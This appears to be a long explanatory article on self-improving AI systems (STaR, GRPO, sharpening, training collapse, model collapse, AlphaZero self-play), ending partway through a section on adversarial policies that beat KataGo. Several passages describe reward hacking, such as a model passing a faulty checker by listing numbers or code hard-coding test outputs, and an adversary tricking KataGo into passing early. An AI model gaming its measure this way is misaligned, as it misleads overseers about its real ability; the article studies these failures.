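# Self-improving AI systems: what has been demonstrated, and how optimising one's own measure goes wrong

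## The parts of a self-improvement loop

An AI system improves itself when its own output is used to make its next version. That output may be training data, practice problems, marks for answers, program code, or changes to the system's weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts). Most such systems build on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most are only partly self-improving, since people usually choose the task, write the scoring rule and decide when to stop. They all share a repeated cycle, the self-improvement loop, in which the system's output gets a score and the score determines what goes into the next version.

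In a very simple self-improvement loop, a language model answers 1,000 sums such as 487 + 356. A small program works out each sum and keeps the model's answers that match, say 600 of them. The developers train the model on those 600 answers, and the new model starts on the next 1,000 sums. The model is the generator, and the checking program is the evaluator. Selection is the rule for which answers to keep, in this case the correct ones, and the update is the training that uses them to produce a new model. Because the model wrote all 600 answers, it can learn from them only which of its own answers were right, and that information comes from the checker.

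Other authors divide the loop differently. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, count five components, because they separate gathering data from selecting it and add a step for refining answers when the model is used. They require that the loop run without continuing human labelling and that each round build on the last. They allow outside tools, so the sums loop qualifies even though its checker is not part of the model. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, need only two phases, one in which the system runs and produces a learning signal and one that makes a lasting change. That change can be made to the weights or to the scaffold, their term for the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model.

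### Measure and target

The share of sums that the checker passes is the loop's measure, the score that the loop raises (many papers call it the proxy). The target is what the builders want, here a model that can add. Measure and target agree only as far as the checker is accurate. If the checker only searches each answer for the correct number, a model that answers every sum with a list of all the numbers from 1 to 2,000 scores 100 per cent, even if it cannot add. If one such list turned up by chance in the first round, selection would keep it, the update would make lists more common, and the measure would rise. Raising the measure in a way that does not serve the target is called reward hacking. It requires no intent to deceive, because the loop keeps whatever passes.

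A held-out set gives some protection. This is a batch of problems, say 200 sums, that the builders keep away from the loop and use only to see whether a gain carries over. It will expose a model that has memorised its practice sums, but not the list trick if the same faulty checker marks the new sums. To catch the list trick, the builders need an outside check, which is an evaluation that the loop neither optimises nor influences, such as an independently written second checker or a person who reads fifty of the answers.

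Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 114 studies of self-improving systems in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. They ask for test problems that played no part in any choice, including which saved version of the model to report, and for a grader that does not share the systematic errors of the evaluator that steered the loop. By their count, 60 per cent of the 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving used test problems that had played no part in selection. An AI assistant did most of the first reading for that count, and the figure was 45 per cent in a random sample that human readers checked.

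Scores also depend on how many tries the model gets. A language model's output is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem on one try in five, and the tries are independent, its pass@1 is 0.2 and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89.

Pass@1 and pass@10 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems and the model solves each on 20 per cent of tries, so average pass@1 is 20 per cent and average pass@10 is 89 per cent. After training, the model solves one problem on 90 per cent of tries and never solves the other. Pass@1 has risen to 45 per cent while pass@10 has fallen to 50 per cent, so whether the model appears to have improved or worsened depends on which measure is used.

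### What the update does

The update in the sums example is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a chosen set of examples. It adjusts the weights to make text like the examples more probable. Fine-tuning on the 600 right answers makes no use of the 400 wrong ones.

In reinforcement learning, the evaluator gives each answer a number, called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. The policy is whatever assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text, so the policy is the model itself.

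Work on self-training often uses a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward counts only in comparison with the others in its group. Suppose the model gives eight answers, two right (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises or lowers each answer's probability according to its score.

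If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A GRPO loop therefore needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always. Any fixed set of such problems shrinks as the model gets better, which is one reason researchers have tried letting models write their own problems.

### Which evaluators are hard to fool

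Some evaluators let wrong answers through much more easily than others. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks evaluators in four levels.

Formal verifiers rank highest, especially proof checkers, which are programs that accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows by a fixed rule. The rules of chess or Go do the same job for games, since they determine who has won without relying on anyone's opinion. A loop can run against such an evaluator for a very long time without accepting a false proof, but it may still prove something nobody wanted if the formal statement fails to capture the intended question.

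The next method is to run a program and test what it does. Tests are reliable only for the cases they contain. A sorting function that stores the correct output for five test lists will pass all five tests but fail to sort any other list. Chen, Wang and Qu think that any fixed benchmark will eventually be gamed.

Learned judges rank third. A judge may be a reward model, which developers train to predict which answers people would prefer, or a language model instructed to grade. Judges can assess qualities that no test covers, such as how good an essay is. In research that Chen, Wang and Qu cite, language-model judges agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time, but their verdicts shifted with the order of the answers and favoured longer answers and the judges' own. Training against a judge that favours length tends to make answers longer.

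The weakest signals are those a model supplies about itself, such as its confidence or the agreement among its samples. A self-agreement reward goes to the answer that most samples give, even if that answer is wrong. The survey also describes an experiment, the Mirror Loop, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with nothing external to check it against. Informational change fell by 55 per cent over the rounds, and a single verification step at the third round raised it again. Because the experiment measured change rather than correctness, it shows that the loops stalled but not whether the answers got worse.

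Chen, Wang and Qu report that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this order, but they call it a qualitative pattern in the papers, "not a measured law". That caution seems right, because they sorted the papers mostly by applying keyword rules to titles and abstracts. In addition, 74 per cent of the papers dated from 2026 and had had little time to attract criticism, and the survey excludes whatever the large AI companies do not publish. Some of the success at the top of the ranking may also reflect greater research effort, a problem the survey partly acknowledges. Mathematics and code have strong, inexpensive evaluators, so experiments there are quick to run and easy to publish, which attracts many researchers. The order is still a sensible first guess about how far to trust a given loop, although the evaluators that are hardest to fool cover the fewest tasks.

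### When the improver changes too

After fifty rounds of the sums loop, the model may add very well, but the same program will still mark its answers and the same training code will still process them. The model will have got better at sums but not at improving models. In recursive self-improvement, the improved system also carries out the next round of improvement, so a gain in the system can become a gain in the improver (the procedure that proposes and makes the changes). *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) suggests checking whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which is about robots, makes the same distinction.

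An improver can change without getting better, so *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires the new version to achieve a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, or a larger improvement with the same resources. Few experiments have tested anything like this. In the audit by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, only 4 of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure ran an earlier and a later procedure on identical starting material with equal budgets.

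The evaluator can also change. Chen, Wang and Qu use the term "bounded self-refinement" only for improvement against a fixed, external evaluator, and contrast it with open-ended loops that also revise the standard of success. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they review fall into the bounded category, generally with automatic scoring and people auditing the results.

The statistician I. J. Good described recursive self-improvement in 1965, long before any system could attempt it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make,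 provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and objected that such a machine would not be humankind's tool at all.

The argument doesn't require one program to rewrite itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people, AI agents and automatic evaluators could carry out the process together. But the argument leaves open how anyone, including the machine, would establish that the new design is better than the old one.

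Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) proposes a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program contains a problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its code and its utility function, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. When it finds a proof that making a rewrite now would yield higher utility than leaving the code alone, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof must also show that rewriting now is better than waiting.

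The machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long. The guarantee also covers only the utility function that the designers wrote down. If they wrote down the wrong one, the machine would make changes that provably increase utility by that function but lead away from what the designers wanted.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Systems that do rewrite their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, replace the proof with a test score, which can rise by luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng analyse a loop that tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and accepts a change whenever its score beats the best so far. If the scores vary only by luck, independently each time, the loop accepts 4.2 useless changes on average. If the errors are also normally distributed, the final score is on average about 2.5 standard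 deviations above the first. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the system appears to gain more than 12 points without improving.

In that calculation, the test is fixed and the system has no influence over it. In many self-improvement loops, however, the model writes the problems, marks the answers, or edits the code that surrounds the tests. This makes it harder to tell what a rising score shows.

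## Training on one's own answers

In the simplest loops, people supply the questions and correct answers, and the model writes only the worked solutions. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) believed *STaR* was the first such loop for a pre-trained language model. They wanted a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Written reasoning is expensive to collect, but questions with known answers are plentiful, so they had the model write the reasoning and used the known answers to decide which reasoning to keep.

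One round of STaR goes like this:

1. The researchers show the model about ten worked examples, then have it reason through each training question and give an answer.
2. They keep the reasoning wherever the final answer matches the key.
3. For each question that the model got wrong, they mark the right answer as a hint and ask again. If the new reasoning reaches that answer, they keep it but delete the hint, so the stored example looks as though the model had managed unaided.
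4. They fine-tune the original model on everything they kept.
5. They start again with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy no longer rises.

Without the hints, failed questions contribute nothing, and the loop stalls once the model stops solving new ones. The effect was clearest in addition. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, at first got fewer than 1 per cent of two-digit sums right, and 32 per cent after one round with hints. Without hints, it learned one length at a time and did badly on three-digit sums until it could do two-digit ones. After 16 rounds, the model got 89.5 per cent of sums right, against 76.3 per cent for a model trained on 10,000 sums with no working shown.

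On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday life, STaR reached 72.5 per cent. The same model fine-tuned on answers alone got 60.0 per cent, and GPT-3, about 30 times larger, got 73.0 per cent. Hints accounted for 3.7 points of STaR's score. These are the best results from the run, so they may slightly overstate how well the method works. On grade-school word problems the score rose from 5.8 to 10.7 per cent, and hints made little difference.

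The loop's weakness is that it checks only the final answer against the key. On a five-choice question, a random guess is right one time in five however bad the reasoning, and the loop then trains on that reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found stored arguments that merely restated the question or assumed their conclusion. When they sampled more randomly to collect more correct answers, more of the right answers came from wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. The loop also needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not start improving this way, even on arithmetic.

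### From STaR to reinforcement learning

STaR is based on expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). A fast apprentice learns to imitate a slow expert, the improved apprentice makes the expert stronger, and the cycle repeats. In a board game, the expert can be the apprentice plus a long search through possible moves. In STaR, a fixed answer key takes the expert's place. Researchers now use "expert iteration" loosely for any loop that samples many attempts, keeps those that pass a check and trains on them.

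Reinforcement learning generalises this further. Suppose each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training follows the slope of the expected total reward. Wrong answers then contribute nothing, because their terms are multiplied by zero. STaR's filter has the same effect, as Zelikman and colleagues point out, although STaR reuses each batch of answers for many training steps. GRPO goes further by also making wrong answers less probable.

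In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's final answer against a key or runs its code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied GRPO to a large base model, one trained only to predict text. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed a set format. This stage used no human-written solutions. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, pass@1 rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

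### Why a model can learn from itself

In some loops, the model grades its own answers without a set of correct answers to compare them with. In theory, this should be futile. The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that processing a signal cannot add information about its source, so a model's output contains no information about the world that isn't already in its weights.

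Accuracy can rise all the same if checking an answer is easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity that they could measure. Let J(f) be the average true quality of the answers from a generator f. Let a verifier g mark those answers, and let f[g] stand for the same answers after filtering or reweighting by g's marks. The generation-verification gap is then

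gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f).

Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 40 per cent of tries. It then marks its own answers, passing 80 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 32 right and 18 wrong ones pass, so 64 per cent of the passed answers are right, a gap of 24 points over the original 40 per cent. If the model passed right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero and training on the passed answers would achieve nothing. The gain in accuracy from a round of training is at least the gap minus whatever accuracy the new model loses in imitating the passed answers.

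Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement (here 24 out of a possible 60, or 0.4). A model that is right 99 per cent of the time can gain only one point, and its remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a simpler test. A verifier picks one of several sampled answers, and the gap is positive if its picks are right more often than single samples. Even picking by majority vote produced a positive gap on three of that paper's test sets.

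The gap is not always there. Song and colleagues took 128 answers per question from models in several families and had each model mark its own. For small models, including one with 7 billion weights, the gap was zero or negative under nearly every marking method, although the models got a fair number of questions right. With the better methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used for pre-training. Most models gained nothing on factual recall tasks. The survey by Chen and colleagues also cites an influential finding that, without external feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse.

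Where Song and colleagues found a gap, it fell to zero within a few rounds, at a rate that did not depend on the model's size, and the answers became less varied. The worked example shows one way the gap can reach zero. If the model always marks a given answer the same way, all 50 answers that passed the first marking will pass a second. The gap is then zero, even though 18 of the 50 are wrong.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask where the extra accuracy comes from, given that no information enters. They propose that the model holds knowledge that ordinary sampling fails to bring out. They define sharpening as any process that tilts a base model towards answers with a higher self-reward, a score computed from the base model alone. In symbols, a sharpened model π̂ approximately satisfies

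π̂(x) ≈ arg max over y of r_self(y | x),

so that for each question x it gives the answer y with the highest self-reward. The self-reward that they study most is the logarithm of the probability that the base model assigns to the whole answer.

A model may need training to give its own most probable answer, because it writes one piece at a time and the most likely first piece does not always begin the most likely answer. Suppose a model opens with "A" 60 per cent of the time and "B" 40 per cent of the time. After "A" there are many possible continuations, and the most likely has a 30 per cent chance. After "B" the model continues in one particular way 90 per cent of the time. The most probable answer starting with "A" therefore has a probability of 0.18 and the most probable one starting with "B" has 0.36, yet a model that always takes the most likely next piece chooses "A". The probability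 of a finished answer is easy to compute, but finding the most probable of all possible answers is intractable in the worst case. Sharpening does some of that search during training, so that the model need not repeat it for every question.

Huang and colleagues analyse two methods. One samples many answers per question, keeps the one with the highest self-reward and fine-tunes on it. The other uses reinforcement learning with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model, and its ideal result is

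π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(r_self(y | x) / β).

When the self-reward is the log-probability, this raises each probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. Two answers at 60 and 40 per cent move to 69 and 31 per cent if β is 1, and to 88 and 12 per cent if β is 0.25. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is true, so if the 60 per cent answer is wrong, the model gives that wrong answer more often.

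So the method works only to the extent that the model's confidence tracks correctness. Huang and colleagues tested this with seven models on six tasks, drawing 50 answers per question and picking the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This often beat generating an answer by choosing the most likely next token at each step. Fine-tuning on the picked answers also helped in the subset of cases they tried. According to their theory, the fine-tuning method also requires coverage, meaning that the base model must already put a reasonable share of its probability on good answers.

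### Does the training add ability?

Training that only reweights a model's answers cannot create new ones, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero. Many researchers use the word "sharpening" in a wider sense that includes loops with an outside checker. On that view, reinforcement learning helps a model find more quickly the solutions that the base model would have found with enough tries.

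*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained on checkable rewards, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one try at each (pass@1). As the number of tries grew into the dozens and hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. Training had made the models better at problems the base models could already solve, but they could no longer solve some of the others, even with many tries.

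Pass@k at large k can count lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses will include the right one about 23 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues read samples of the base models' reasoning on hard problems and found valid solutions, so luck does not explain the whole result. There is also evidence of narrowing from other kinds of training. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) cites 2024 work by Wu and colleagues in which repeated fine-tuning raised pass@1 but reduced the variety of outputs and worsened performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

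Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that most such experiments stop after a few hundred steps and concentrate on mathematics, on which models have already been trained heavily. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. They penalised drift from a reference copy of the model, and periodically replaced that copy with a more recent one. The trained model outperformed the starting model over a wide range of k, and solved some tasks that the starting model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, performance at large k still fell, which fits what Yue and colleagues had found.

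This reply is plausible because the reweighting argument treats each question separately, but the model uses the same weights for all of them, so practice on one can change its answers to another. In the STaR addition experiment, the researchers added longer sums late in training, and the model then solved many nine- and ten-digit sums although it had never trained on those lengths. Few people would describe that as making old answers more likely, even if the untrained model gave those answers a tiny probability.

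Part of the dispute is about what "ability" should mean. Pass@k is a useful measure of ability only if someone can recognise the right answer among the k samples. With a proof checker, a base model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries may be useful, and training that narrows its range of answers does damage. A person with one question and no checker gets almost nothing from that model but a great deal from the trained one.

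The sceptics' point is the more important one for self-improvement over many rounds. Strozzi (2026) summarises it as "amplifies but does not compound". If a loop only concentrates probability already in the model, each round leaves less to concentrate. The prolonged-training result suggests that varied problems can push this limit back, but it does not show that one round's gain makes the next round's gain larger.

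### A rise followed by a collapse

A model trained on its own answers can lose its gains even when a program checks every answer. Lin trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an openly available model with about 7 billion weights, to solve programming-contest problems in Python. A program ran each solution and rewarded it only if it passed all the tests. Lin used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that raises each sampled answer's probability in proportion to its reward. Pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, rose from 25 to 81 per cent in the first 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200. Reward hacking cannot explain this fall, because it would have kept the measured score high.

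That run used one seed (one setting of the random choices in training), and its curve is noisy. Each point is the share of 16 samples that pass on a single randomly chosen problem, so the reading depends on how hard that problem is. The readings of 25 and 81 per cent match 4 and 13 passes out of 16. This noise is unlikely to explain a long slide to zero, but it may partly explain the height of the peak.

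Lin also restarted training from copies of the model saved at steps 50, 100 and 150. After 20 more steps, the three runs ended at 81, 77 and 0 per cent respectively, and Lin concludes that the collapsed model could not recover. But the averages over those 20 steps were much closer, at 27, 31 and 24 per cent, and the supposedly collapsed copy from step 150 started at 41 per cent.

Better evidence comes from the repeated runs. Lin trained models of 3 and 7 billion weights in chains of ten short campaigns, each of 20 steps and each starting from a model saved in the one before. Most conditions had five seeds. Scores again tended to rise and then drop within a campaign, and every 7B chain under plain REINFORCE had at least one campaign that ended below 30 per cent of its own peak. Lin then compared three remedies:

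- Early stopping sets the length of the next campaign to the step at which the last one peaked plus three, within limits, and continues from the model saved at that peak.
- Between-run memory compares each campaign's final score with its peak, and uses the record to decide whether the next campaign should go ahead as planned, run shorter or start again from the basic settings.
- GRPO replaces REINFORCE as the training method.

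The average pass@1 at the end of the ten campaigns, in per cent, was:

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | 4.9 | 11.8 |
| REINFORCE with memory | 9.5 | 13.8 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2 | 22.2 |
| GRPO alone | 6.8 | 20.7 |
| GRPO with memory | 4.7 | 20.4 |
| GRPO with early stopping | not reported | 17.0 |

Memory helped the small model in four of five seeds and made no clear difference to the larger one. Early stopping and GRPO both did well at 7B, but early stopping had only three seeds there, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 14 to 28. GRPO left the drop within each campaign almost unchanged, at about 17 points, but its gains carried over better from one campaign to the next. Lin expected early stopping and GRPO to work well together. The combination did slightly better than GRPO alone in two of three seeds, but in the third the score fell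 to zero in the last campaign.

A penalty for drifting from a reference model, a common safeguard, did not help either. In a separate test with longer campaigns, the penalised runs peaked at 94 to 100 per cent and ended every campaign at 10 per cent or less.

Lin reports that the untrained 7B model scored 25 per cent on a held-out set of Python problems. If that figure is comparable with the table, no remedy beat the untrained model on average, which is a good reason to include an untrained control in any such experiment. But the damage depends on the test. After five campaigns of plain REINFORCE, the 7B model scored 12.3 per cent on that held-out set and 41.5 per cent on another. An untrained 32B model scored 37.7 and 34.2 per cent respectively on the same two sets.

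Lin attributes the collapse to over-optimisation within a single task. In this account, early training strengthens useful habits the model already had, and later training narrows it to a few brittle patterns that happened to earn reward, overwriting its broader knowledge of programming. The kind of task never changed, which rules out the explanation that the model forgot an old task while learning a new one. But the narrowing is Lin's interpretation. The main experiments tracked pass@1 but not the variety of the programs, and an unstable training method could produce similar curves.

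The falls may also be less sudden than reported. On average, 78 per cent of the fall from peak to end came in a single step, which Lin interprets as a sudden collapse. But readings that each come from a different problem would jump about in much the same way, and the highest of 20 noisy readings will nearly always exceed the last one, even if the model has not changed. There is fairly good evidence that these runs often fail to hold their gains. There is little evidence about why they fail, and nearly all of it comes from one model family on one kind of task. The only exception is a short run on Gemma-3-4B, which went from 0 to 33 per cent and back to 0.

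Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, saw a slower decline in a different training loop. Their model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote its own mathematics problems and took its most common answer to each as correct. Held-out accuracy peaked at round 4 of 15 and later fell. They list reward hacking, loss of variety, and the closing of the generation-verification gap as explanations from earlier work.

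They also tracked two measures of the text's variety and one of the randomness of the model's choices. None of these gave a clear warning, but a measure of novelty did. After each round, they fitted a small language model to that round's problems and answers, then checked how much harder the next round's text was for it to predict. The difference reached zero at round 3, one round before the peak. They argue that the model then keeps fitting text it can already produce. This was a single run, and it does not settle what happened in Lin's run, where the problems and tests came from outside.

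### When nothing checks the output

Model collapse is a different failure that can occur when each generation of a model trains on unfiltered output from the previous one, even if no reward is involved.

A bell curve can show how training on one's own answers reduces variety. Suppose heights in a population average 170 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Someone measures 20 people, calculates their average height and spread, and draws 20 imaginary people from the bell curve with those values. They then fit a new curve to the imaginary people, draw 20 more from it, and repeat the process. A sample of 20 usually contains nobody very tall or very short, and fitting a curve to it does not restore them. If the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is calculated as the average squared distance from the sample's mean, its expected value is multiplied by 1 − 1/20, or 0.95, in every round.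 After 100 rounds it is 0.6 per cent of its original value.

The average drifts as well, because each sample's mean is slightly off and the next round starts from that mean. Over 100 rounds, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of almost 10 cm. Eventually everyone in the population is almost the same height, which may be far from the true average. Larger samples only delay this. With 1,000 people per round, the factor is 0.999.

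Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed the same process in language models in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*. They fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement for that text, fine-tuned the next model on the replacement, and repeated this for several generations. Rare material disappeared first, and then the text degenerated. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original text in each round, the degradation was minor.

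Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the alarming results depend on throwing the old data away. They proved that in linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line or plane to data, the error keeps growing if each generation's output replaces the previous data, but stays below a fixed limit over any number of generations if the output is added to all the earlier data. Their experiments with models of text, molecules and images showed the same contrast.

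The bell curve shows why this works. If each round uses the original 20 people together with 20 imaginary ones, the original people make up half of the data, so the pooled variance can never fall below half of theirs. The expected average also moves halfway back towards the original average in each round. Errors therefore no longer accumulate without limit, though the imaginary people still add no information about the real population.

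The outcome therefore depends on whether new output replaces the original data or is added to it. Developers seldom have reason to delete their old data, so the worst case is unlikely to result from a deliberate training policy. It is a more realistic worry for text they gather from the web, where the share written by models may grow without anyone being able to separate it out.

A checker can also bring in outside information, and Song and colleagues cite evidence that a reliable one can help prevent collapse. But a checker can only filter the answers the model produces. If a rare and elegant proof is missing from one round's samples, the next model is slightly less likely to produce it. A loop can therefore keep every false answer out of its training data and still lose variety. STaR is partly protected against this because it restarts each round from the original model, whereas Lin's chains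 carried their altered weights forward.

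## Playing against oneself

The loops described so far depend on questions that somebody else wrote, and a model that keeps improving gradually exhausts them. A two-player game has no such limit, because one program can play both sides and the rules determine who won. Training in which a system supplies its own opponent or problems is called self-play.

Board games are the strongest case for self-play. The evaluator makes no mistakes and uses almost no compute, so the program can play as many games as its hardware allows. Because the program plays itself, its opponent is always about as strong as it is. This matters because a program learns little from games that always end the same way, just as it learns little from GRPO questions that it always gets right or always gets wrong. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and gets little idea which moves were better.

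### The AlphaZero loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. It has a single neural network. Given a board position, the network produces a probability for each move, written p, and a number v that predicts the result. The weights start out random, and the loop then runs as follows:

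1. Before each move, the program searches ahead through many possible continuations. It favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the network considers probable, and that lead to positions with a high v.
2. The program counts how often the search visited each move. These counts give a second set of probabilities, π, from which it picks the move to play.
3. At the end of the game, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
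4. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

and the updated network plays the next games.

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search, and the third discourages very large weights. Suppose the network gives a certain move a 10 per cent chance, but the search finds that the move wins a piece and spends 60 per cent of its visits on it. Training moves the network's 10 per cent towards 60. The next search starts from better probabilities, so it can use more of its visits on moves that are harder to judge.

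This is expert iteration, with the search as the expert. It does more than make the network more confident in the moves it already prefers, because the search works out consequences that the network had not computed, and the rules determine the game's result, z. The search relies on v, the network's estimate of that result, but training on finished games keeps correcting that estimate.

By Silver and colleagues' ratings, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, and Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, in less than two. Training was short but used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the network. In 100-game matches at one minute per move, AlphaZero scored 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish, and 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second,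 while Stockfish examined 70 million.

Stockfish and Elmo were good outside checks on AlphaZero, because people had designed how they evaluated positions largely by hand and AlphaZero had not trained against them. In Go, AlphaZero beat AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program trained in nearly the same way, by 60 games to 40. That result is weaker evidence of general strength, since programs trained so similarly may share blind spots.

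In AlphaGo Zero's training, a new network began generating the training games only if it won 55 per cent of its games against the best network so far. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network. Both methods reward a program for beating itself or a similar version of itself, which does not guarantee that it will be hard for other opponents to beat.

### How every version can win without improving

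Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors, and each new version trains only against the one before. Version 1 always plays rock. Version 2 learns to always play paper and wins every game. Version 3 learns to always play scissors and beats version 2 every time. Version 4 learns to always play rock, which makes it identical to version 1. Each new version would pass a 55 per cent gate, and a rating calculated from these matches would keep rising, even though anyone who had watched a few games could beat all four versions.

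The trouble is that the game is non-transitive: paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, but scissors does not beat rock. Exploitability is a better measure of how safe a strategy is. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, define it as how much the best possible opponent gains beyond the value of the game, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. For a strategy π,

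exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − u*,

where u(σ, π) is the average payoff to an opponent who plays strategy σ, and u* is that opponent's payoff under perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, u* is zero. A program that always plays rock loses every game to paper, so its exploitability is 1, and so is that of every other version in the example. If a program plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper gains 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game. Playing each move a third of the time brings exploitability down to zero.

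That last strategy also only breaks even against a player who always chooses rock, so a strategy can be hard to exploit without being good at winning. A builder has to decide which to aim for.

Some forms of self-play avoid the cycle. If each version trains against the average of all its predecessors, that average gradually approaches playing each move one third of the time. In theory, idealised self-play of this kind reaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

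Nobody can compute the exploitability of a Go program, because Go has about 10^172 possible positions. Researchers instead freeze the program and train a new opponent solely to beat it. The opponent's success gives a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might win more. *GARIP* (2026) applied this test to programs trained by self-play on several small games. In games where plain self-play went round in cycles, tying the program to a running average of its past versions made it harder to exploit. In a game without cycles, plain self-play did better. The new opponent won 25 per cent of its games against the plain version and 43 per cent against the averaged version.

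Earlier work cited by Wang and colleagues gave some reason to expect Go to be a safe case. It argued that games like Go become more transitive as the players get stronger, so cycles should matter little at high levels of play.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested that expectation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by a version of the AlphaZero loop. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights. It started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because a random player would lose nearly every game to KataGo at full strength, the researchers began with early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger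 ones as the adversary started to win. Later they also let KataGo search further.

Their first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that prevented such passes and repeated the attack.

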